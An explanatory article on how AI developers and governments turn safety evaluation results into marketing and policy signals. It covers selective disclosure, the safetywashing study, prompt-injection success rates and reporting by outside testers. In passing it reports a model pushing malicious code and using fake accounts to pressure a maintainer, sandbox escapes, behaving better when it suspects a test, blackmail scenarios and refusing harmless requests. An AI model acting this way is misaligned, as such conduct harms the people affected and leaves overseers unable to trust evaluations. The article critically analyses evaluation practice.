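# Safety evaluation results as marketing and competitive signals

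## What safety evaluations are and who cites their results

A safety evaluation is a test of an AI model for dangerous abilities, resistance to misuse, or unwanted behaviour of its own. AI developers run these tests before they release a product, and governments and independent organisations run them too. Developers usually report the results in a system card, a long document that they publish with the model to describe the tests and their limits. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which let people compare models by giving them the same tasks and scoring them by the same rule.

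Developers use safety evaluation results to decide whether a model is fit to release. Customers, investors, journalists and ministers read them for other reasons. Companies can quote results that help them sell products or shares, and governments can quote results that suggest their country is ahead.

### What a good score means

Evaluations of dangerous abilities are meant to show what a model could do if someone gave it a harmful task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists abilities including hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, deception and AI research itself. A low score is good news for the public, but a company can use either a low or a high score to promote its model. It can cite a low score as evidence that the model is safe to release, and a high score on a hacking test as evidence that the model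 is powerful, since breaking into a network takes much the same skill as finding the security flaws that need patching.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Completing an attack shows that a model is capable of it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been given too little time, poor tools or a clumsy prompt. The Singapore document warns that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested Claude Mythos Preview on 35 hacking puzzles from Cybench, a public benchmark. The model solved every puzzle in all ten trials, and Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative about the best models.

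Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. To test them, people write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get an answer the model should refuse, or try agent hijacking, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads to divert it from its user's task. A lower success rate for the attacker is better. But a filter can also err by blocking a nurse's question about a drug dose, and customers notice that error first. In September 2026, when Anthropic was close to a share offering and its rival OpenAI was in the earlier stages of one, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared the two companies' messages. Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, while OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. The percentage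 alone doesn't show whether the reduction would come from a more accurate filter or a looser one.

The remaining kind of evaluation tests whether a model deceives, breaks rules or exceeds its instructions when nobody has asked it to. Researchers call a model aligned if it reliably acts as its developers and users intend. A low rate of misbehaviour is good news, but it doesn't mean the risk is low. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned to date on nearly every measure, but also probably its greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Anthropic also admitted that its automated audits hadn't made clear how severe the problems in early versions could be.

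Tests of ability can reveal bad behaviour by accident. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concerns a July 2026 hacking evaluation in which the model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

### Who does the testing

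Developers run most safety evaluations themselves. They have full access to the model, the largest budgets and a stake in the results. Outside testers are somewhat more independent. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures how much work models can do on their own, and Apollo Research looks for deception and hidden goals. The two government bodies that matter most in the cases that follow are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the standards agency in the United States Commerce Department. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments names METR, UK AISI and CAISI as bodies that have tested its models.

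An outside tester still depends on the developer for access, at least until the model goes on sale. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. They proposed three levels for describing a tester's access and information. A model can be called "independently tested" at the lowest level, where the tester can only send prompts and read answers and has minimal information about the model, or at the highest, where the tester can examine the model's internal workings and has comprehensive information about it.

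The developer may also choose the tester. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. In the system card that covers Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. That may well be accurate, but readers of the card had no pre-release finding from UK AISI to compare it with.

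### One result on its way to the public

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network (a "cyber range"). An attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The testers had directed Mythos Preview to attack and had given it network access. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

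In the system card, Anthropic described what is almost certainly the same result, without naming the tester. It reported that the model had solved a corporate network simulation that no other frontier model had completed. It kept the caveat about weak defences and disclosed that the model had failed on another range, which simulates industrial equipment. It omitted the success rate of 3 in 10 and changed the 20 hours to "over 10 hours". The second change makes the feat look smaller, so not every change favours the seller.

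Anthropic used the launch post to announce Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work, with up to $100 million in usage credits. It also urged defenders to act at once because AI abilities were likely to advance substantially within months. A measurement on one undefended network thus became part of a general argument for urgency.

Ministers cited the finding within days. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter of 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told British business leaders that UK AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". They didn't mention the success rate or that the test had no defenders. Their advice was modest (install updates, keep backups, get certified) and matched the institute's own. They also praised the institute as "the most advanced capability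 of any government in the world" for understanding such systems, so the finding served as publicity for the institute as well as the model.

A week later the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation and called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. The ministers' wording and Ofcom's both have some basis, because UK AISI had reported continued improvement on isolated hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. A reader who saw only one of the letters would not learn of both results. Journalists supplied the missing caveats. The Record reported the limits of the test alongside the ministers' letter and quoted researchers, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who thought early claims risked overstating the immediate threat.

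Anthropic's progress report on Glasswing, published a month into the programme, comes closest to sales material. Anthropic wrote that partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their software, and cited as outside support UK AISI's report that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of its cyber ranges. A newer version of the model achieved this. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quoted the institute's figures for that version, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on the industrial range. Calling the model the first to solve both ranges is much better marketing than saying it failed seven of ten attempts on the harder one, though both descriptions of the runs are accurate.

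Anthropic presented the subject to investors in yet another form in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before its first public sale of shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted the prospectus's warning that people could misuse the models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks". The Glasswing material treated skill at hacking as a reason to want the model, but securities law gives a company strong reasons to list the same skill as a risk. The warning covers a whole category of harm and gives investors no way to judge how likely it is.

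### Signals and selective disclosure

These readers rely on second-hand claims mostly because they have no alternative. A buyer cannot inspect a model's safety before paying for it, and often can't afterwards, since the worst failures are rare. The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, using the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only the price of an average one, so the owners of good cars have less reason to sell. By the same logic, a developer that spends heavily on safety cannot earn the money back unless it can convince someone that the spending worked.

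Announcing that a model is safe costs a careless developer no more than a careful one, so the announcement tells buyers little. A costly signal can tell them more. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that such a signal is informative when it is worth its cost only to senders who have the quality it advertises. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to any developer, and the action that earns it costs a careful developer $60 million and a careless one $150 million. Only the careful developer will take the action, so buyers can draw the right conclusion. If the action costs each of them $60 million, both will take it and buyers will learn nothing. Withholding a finished model might be an informative signal if the developer actually gives up revenue that a careless rival could not afford to lose.

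Developers can also make their safety claims credible for less money by making them checkable. A developer that lets a government institute publish whatever it finds takes a risk that a careless developer would rather avoid. Rivals and critics can repeat the test themselves if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters.

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument that voluntary disclosure should reveal the whole truth. Suppose ten developers each have a different verified safety score, from 1 to 10. Buyers assume that a developer who doesn't publish is average, 5.5, so everyone with a 6 or better publishes. The remaining developers average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 publish too. This continues until only the developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can infer its score from its silence.

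AI buyers can infer a bad result from a missing safety score only if they know that every developer has a score, and on which test. They rarely know either. The developer can choose the test, the settings and the rivals on the chart, and an outsider can't tell an unpublished bad result from a test that nobody ran. If two equally safe models take ten tests, with even odds on each, each developer can expect to win about five and can publish a chart showing only those wins.

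### Does advertising safety help?

People who welcome safety advertising argue that if customers and investors reward good results, developers have a commercial reason to produce them, and rivals have to follow. They also argue that publishing results gives critics something to check. The Mythos 5.1 system card offers some support for this view because it includes something a purely promotional document would probably omit. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in hacking evaluations.

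The opposing view is that once a test helps to sell a product, the developer will choose, run and describe it with the sale in mind. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated that a model was safe. He added that their tests drew out less than the models could do, and that the companies shared too little for outsiders to judge by how much. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes companies testing models on narrow tasks and then making sweeping claims about broad abilities, which go on to influence regulation and investment. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, argues that a score becomes consequential when someone translates it into a statement about risk or readiness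 for release. Critics call the worst of this safetywashing, which means presenting gains in general ability, or weak evidence, as progress on safety.

The two camps agree on more than they seem to. Both expect developers to publish flattering results. They disagree about how often an unsafe developer could publish the same ones, and that varies from case to case. Five questions help to find out:

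- Who chose the test? A developer that picks its own can pick one it expects to do well on.
- Who was in the comparison? A model can look safe beside a weak rival, or look like a leap beside an old one.
- What dropped out between the measurement and the claim? For The Last Ones it was the success rate and, in the ministers' letter, the missing defenders.
- Who gained? The answer may include the tester, or a government, as well as the developer.
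- What would have happened after a bad result? Suppose a safe model leads to a published pass nine times in ten. If an unsafe model does so one time in ten, a published pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the developer can rerun the test, or swap it for another, until the unsafe model passes eight times in ten, the same announcement multiplies those odds by only nine-eighths.

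## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Those five questions assume that a safety test measures safety, but some tests mostly measure capability, and a developer can raise its score on them just by training a bigger model. In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the term "safetywashing" by analogy with greenwashing, in which a polluting company advertises its good deeds for the environment. A commenter on the forum post *Beware safety washing* pointed out that the analogy is weak because anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, whereas people disagree about the right approach to AI safety, so it is hard to show that a company is getting it wrong.

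*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which shares its title with Scholl's post, examined whether safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Outsiders can check this without judging how safe any model is. Where the rankings match, a buyer may learn from a better safety score only that the model is more capable.

### How the study worked

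The researchers analyzed 26 open-weight chat models with between half a billion and 180 billion parameters. They separately analyzed 27 base models, which have learned from text but haven't had the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

The researchers tested each model on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exams). Some benchmarks are harder than others, so the researchers put the scores on one scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation. On a benchmark with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 75 becomes 1.5.

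They then used principal component analysis to turn each model's 12 rescaled scores, z₁ to z₁₂, into one number:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The method chooses weights, w₁ to w₁₂, that spread the models' overall scores as far apart as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, the weights are similar and the overall score is much like an average. This score accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

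Finally, the researchers used the Spearman correlation to compare the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking on the capability score. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The paper reports it as a percentage, so 0.82 appears as 82%. The researchers flipped the scores on benchmarks where lower was safer, so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

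The researchers counted correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they noted that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at about 0.82. The general-ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

### Which scores rise with capability

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

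| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
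| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people have used in practice | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
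| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The amount of computing power used in training predicted some safety scores just as well. Its correlation with ETHICS scores, for example, was also 0.82.

Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour may not. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, but a model that can do so may still behave badly. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what the model does, and more capable models did worse on both. The researchers warned against relying on this distinction without measuring, because similar-sounding tests often gave different results.

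BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has two sets of questions. The first leaves out information needed to answer, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. Scores on this set had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. The second set supplies the missing fact, which turns the questions into reading comprehension, and the correlation was 0.77. BBQ includes the second set for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported scores on it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

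The choice of formula matters too. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, the version of the formula in the paper simplifies to:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The Brier score, where lower is better, adds a term for calibration error to a term that depends on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but reports 100% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The overconfident model scores better because it is right more often. Across the chat models, the Brier score on MMLU questions had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that keeps only the calibration term had a correlation of 0.20.

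### A truthful launch post that misleads

A hypothetical company builds four models by the same method, each larger than the last, and gives them identical safety training. It tests them on a general exam, a "truthfulness" benchmark about popular myths, and 100 jailbreaks. The figures are invented.

| Model | Parameters | General exam | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion | 45% | 41% | 70 |
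| B | 20 billion | 58% | 52% | 72 |
| C | 80 billion | 71% | 66% | 69 |
| D | 300 billion | 84% | 79% | 71 |

The models rank in the same order on truthfulness as on the exam, so the rank correlation between the two is 1. The rank correlation between jailbreak scores and exam scores is 0.

The company could announce D as "our most truthful model yet, scoring 79% on a leading safety benchmark, up from 66%". That would be true, but readers would probably assume that the company had found a way to make its models more honest, when D just knows more and therefore recognises more myths. The announcement would also leave out that D refuses about as many jailbreaks as A did, and can probably give more useful help to anyone whose jailbreak works.

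A reader with the whole table could separate the two effects. A straight line through the results for A, B and C predicts a truthfulness score of 78% for a model with D's exam mark. D's score is therefore only one point higher than its general ability would suggest, although the advertised gain was thirteen points. Ren and colleagues call this extra improvement differential safety progress, and argue that only this kind of progress justifies a claim of improved safety.

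### What a correlation leaves open

Model D's users do get fewer myths, and someone asking about vaccines benefits from a correct answer regardless of how the model produced it. Ren and colleagues accept that a safety property can be real and still improve as models become more capable. In such cases they advise researchers to work on something else, since larger models will probably fix the problem anyway. That advice makes sense for allocating a research budget, but it is less useful to people who have to use the current model in the meantime.

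A high correlation also doesn't show that any particular developer neglected safety. The companies that can afford the largest models can also afford the most safety work, which could make capability and safety scores rise together. Even a correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variation in the rankings unexplained (1 − 0.82² = 0.33). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models from different developers differed in safety even when their scores on two knowledge tests were similar. After the researchers adjusted for those scores, the developer accounted for roughly 57% of the remaining variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The study included only a few models from each developer, so the percentage is rough, and the results can't show what the developers did differently.

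Training can also change the correlation. In Ren and colleagues' study, resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.79 with capability among base models and −0.31 among chat models. Base models haven't learned to refuse, so the more capable ones are probably just better at carrying out harmful requests. The weaker correlation among chat models suggests that safety training reduced this effect, although the two groups don't contain exactly the same models.

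As the researchers acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark with random scores would also have a correlation near zero. With only 26 models, chance would produce a positive or negative correlation stronger than about 0.39 roughly one time in twenty. The results for CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval and the jailbreaks are therefore compatible with no relationship.

The paper's broadest and weakest conclusion is that alignment theory, which reasons from large future risks back to present research problems, is a counterproductive guide for safety research. The alignment benchmarks Ren and colleagues tested were MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which reward answers that people like. Someone worried that a model might deceive its developers wouldn't look for evidence in either. The researchers say that if such problems persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks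 fail to capture them. Their results are a good reason to distrust those benchmarks, but they don't show whether the theory is useful.

Ren and colleagues' recommendations are easier to defend. They say that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability, and that designers should look for safety properties that don't simply improve as models become more capable. Developers should stop using benchmarks that correlate highly with capability as evidence of safety, and should recheck the correlations as training methods change. Given what had happened with BBQ, Ren and colleagues doubted that instructions for proper use would be enough. They preferred benchmarks that are hard to misuse, such as a calibration measure that excludes accuracy. Their companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, advised researchers to "focus on safety problems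 that aren't solved with scale".

### Wider audits of AI testing

Later reviews found similar problems well beyond safety benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were open to dispute. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate, because experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

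Just 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. On a 200-question test, a lead of 83% to 80% could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of that difference is about four points.

One of the review's eight recommendations is to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose marks for formatting on a test meant to measure something else. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the extra skill separately and adjusting the score for it. Ren and colleagues' correlation is a crude version of this check that treats general ability as the extra skill.

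*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models evaluated in 18,574 papers, in fields such as medicine, law and education, with the best models publicly available at the time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises a model's general ability in one number, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Yet an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

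The size of the gap is uncertain because fewer than a fifth of the papers Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a test date. Among 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun any experiments, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change with a newer model.

They compare their audit with the safetywashing study, but safetywashing makes a product look safer than the evidence supports, whereas testing an old model usually makes AI look weaker than it is. In research on dangerous abilities, testing an old model could also give false reassurance. If researchers test a cheap, outdated model and report that "AI" is no help in making a poison, readers learn little about the models a poisoner could use today.

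### The same test on newer models

Ren and colleagues' own results have become dated in the same way. The team tested open-weight models available by mid-2024 and included a leading closed model, GPT-4o, only in a side comparison of capability.

The closest replication, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), used much newer models. It ran 53 of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark. The average difference was small: 0.04 overall and 0.06 among models released from October 2024 onwards. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models did worse. A statistical analysis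 of individual answers, using item response theory, gave broadly similar results.

Refusal was an exception, as jailbreak resistance had been in 2024. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so better scores on one kind of benchmark tended to come with worse scores on the other (a correlation of −0.42). A company that reports only how often its model refuses harmful requests may be advertising an overcautious model.

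Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, give less clear results. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA (the 2024 study had counted GPQA as a safety benchmark). Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, more capable models did better on simulated retail tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. Capability had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). In fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44. When the researchers roughly doubled the number of models, the correlation for jailbreaks moved to 0.34 and the one for fictional scenarios to −0.16, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10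 between safety and users' ratings of the models.

Launch charts often compare fewer than seven models, and comparisons that small can be badly misleading. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

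The same study shows that a weak model can look safe. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each task they complete. Its score doesn't separate a model that refuses from one that tries and fails. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models, had the best result. On another benchmark, R-Judge, models read records of agents' actions and decide which are unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, and a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

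Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ's accuracy score, averaged over the questions with and without the missing fact, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. BBQ was still the only bias benchmark OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025, and the only one Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

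## Safety scores and outside testers in product launches

Developers usually report scores on benchmarks like BBQ deep in a system card, where few customers look. The card can run to hundreds of pages, so customers are more likely to read the launch post, a short announcement published the same day. The post has room for a chart and one or two safety claims, and readers often need the system card to learn what those claims mean.

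### Claude Opus 4.5 and prompt injection

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described the model as "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model in the industry". Prompt injection is the use of hidden instructions to hijack an agent. This matters to a business that lets an AI agent handle its email, since anyone can send an email containing such instructions.

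Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, built the benchmark and ran it. The attacks came from a public competition, held with UK AISI's support, in which people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Anthropic's launch chart gave the percentage of cases in which an attacker had succeeded at least once after 1, 10 and 100 attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
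|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Opus 4.5 had the best result in every column, so the claim was accurate for these models. But only two of them came from other companies, which is a narrow basis for a claim about the whole industry. "Harder to trick" is also limited reassurance for a customer, because an attacker with 100 attempts got through in 63% of cases, and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing.

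The attacker succeeded at least once in 34% of cases after ten attempts and in 63% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of working, those figures would have been 38% (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99%. Opus 4.5 therefore resisted all hundred attempts in 37% of cases and was much easier to fool in others. A customer would want to know which cases its own product resembles, but can't learn that from the average.

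In a separate post about web browsing the same day, Anthropic reported that its own automated attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Opus 4.5 with new safeguards on. It warned that even 1% left a meaningful risk. This figure and the 63% describe the same model, so a salesperson could quote the lower one and a competitor the higher. They differ because the tests used different attacks, safeguards and numbers of attempts.

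Anthropic again reported a Gray Swan result in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, writing that the model had achieved the best result yet on one of the company's external benchmarks for prompt injection. In the same paragraph, Anthropic described the model's overall resistance to attacks as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, with scores between the two on coding and computer-use tests. Quoting only the record would be accurate but would lead customers to expect a larger improvement than Anthropic had found.

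### Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic's launch post of 9 November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, opens with achievements such as solving two open problems in black hole physics. It explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

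Anthropic's sales page for Claude Fable 5.2 compares the model with its predecessors and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 14 benchmarks. None measures the model's own misbehaviour or its resistance to jailbreaks. On those subjects, Anthropic says it tests its models extensively and refers customers to the system card.

The table does include dangerous abilities, as selling points. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, the Fable 5.2 column lists a score of 76.3%, against 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a small label, the 76.3% belongs to Mythos 5.2, which Fable customers can't use without approval. An older, less capable model often answers their cybersecurity questions. A footnote adds that each company's score comes from its own set of tasks, so the 15-point lead could partly reflect easier questions. Anthropic did include some comparisons it lost, such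 as business workflows, where Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%.

The biology results in the system card could also serve as either marketing or safety evidence. Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours to complete difficult research tasks with Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the graders' estimate that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A drug company would see that as a reason to buy. Anthropic used the exercise to help decide whether the model had crossed its higher threshold for biological weapons risk, and concluded that it hadn't. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what score would have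 changed it.

Launch tables sometimes show that safeguards lower a model's performance. In September 2026, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in one table for the first time. The software blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to security. A developer that cared only about sales would have little reason to publish that figure, although it may also encourage customers to apply for Mythos.

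paddo found a less convenient detail in the system card. In Anthropic's own tests of attacks on the model, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, the older one that takes over when the safeguards detect a risky request. The safeguards had handed the conversation to a model that was easier to attack.

Fallback models also make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when independent testers tried Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. In the coding tool, testers had to search a separate log to find out which prompts those were. Testers who connected their own software got a refusal instead, and could either count it as a failure or let Opus 4.8 try. Two careful testers could therefore publish different scores labeled "Fable 5".

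OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month as Fable 5.2. Reuters had reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI later said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The delay was a stronger signal than calling a model safe in a launch post, because OpenAI had to give up more. Customers might reasonably infer that GPT-6.2 passed the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, but only if OpenAI kept the same tests and pass mark.

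GPT-6.2's best-known launch result measured ability rather than safety, but it shows how much a test's setup can affect the score. The model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup.

### Counting sandbox escapes

A sandbox is a closed computing environment that keeps a model from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%. Because Anthropic had made escape easier, the test measures a model's inclination to escape more than its skill at escaping.

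The public learned of the result through news coverage of the launch. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported it alongside the model's greater skill at finding security flaws, so readers learned that the model was both more capable and better behaved.

Whether there were "fewer" escapes depends on which model Mythos 5.2 is compared with. Its escape rate was 92% lower than that of Mythos 5, released in June, but about the same as that of Opus 5.5, which had been on sale since September. The difference from Opus 5.5 was only 0.2 percentage points. If Anthropic had run 1,000 scenarios on each model, that would be 31 escapes against 33, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points.

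In its June launch post, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", and said Fable 5's would be similar because the two shared an underlying model. This claim came from an automated assessment of several kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and helping users with misuse, so it doesn't contradict the finding that Mythos 5 used forbidden credentials or files in 39% of sandbox scenarios. But a customer who read only the launch post would not have expected that rate.

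A more serious weakness of the 3.1% figure is that a model may behave unusually well when it suspects a test, so its results may be a poor guide to its behavior outside tests. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

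Suppose a model suspects a test in a fraction s of the scenarios. It misbehaves at rate a when it is suspicious and at rate b when it isn't. Then:

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

For example, if the model is suspicious in 96% of scenarios (s = 0.96), a published escape rate of 3.1% is compatible with very different values of b, the escape rate in the other 4%. If suspicion makes no difference, the rates with and without suspicion, a and b, are both 3.1%. If the model never escapes when it is suspicious, every escape must come from the other 4% of scenarios, and b is 0.031 ÷ 0.04, or 77.5%. If it escapes only when it is suspicious, b is zero.

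If s were 0.5, b could be at most 6.2%. The more often a model suspects a test, the less we can infer from a good score about its behaviour when it doesn't suspect one.

The 77.5% is an upper limit, and nobody has measured anything like it. UK AISI's 96% comes from different tests, and a model may consider a possibility without believing it. But the same doubt affects the comparison with Mythos 5, because if Mythos 5.2 is better at recognising tests, that could explain part of the fall from 39%.

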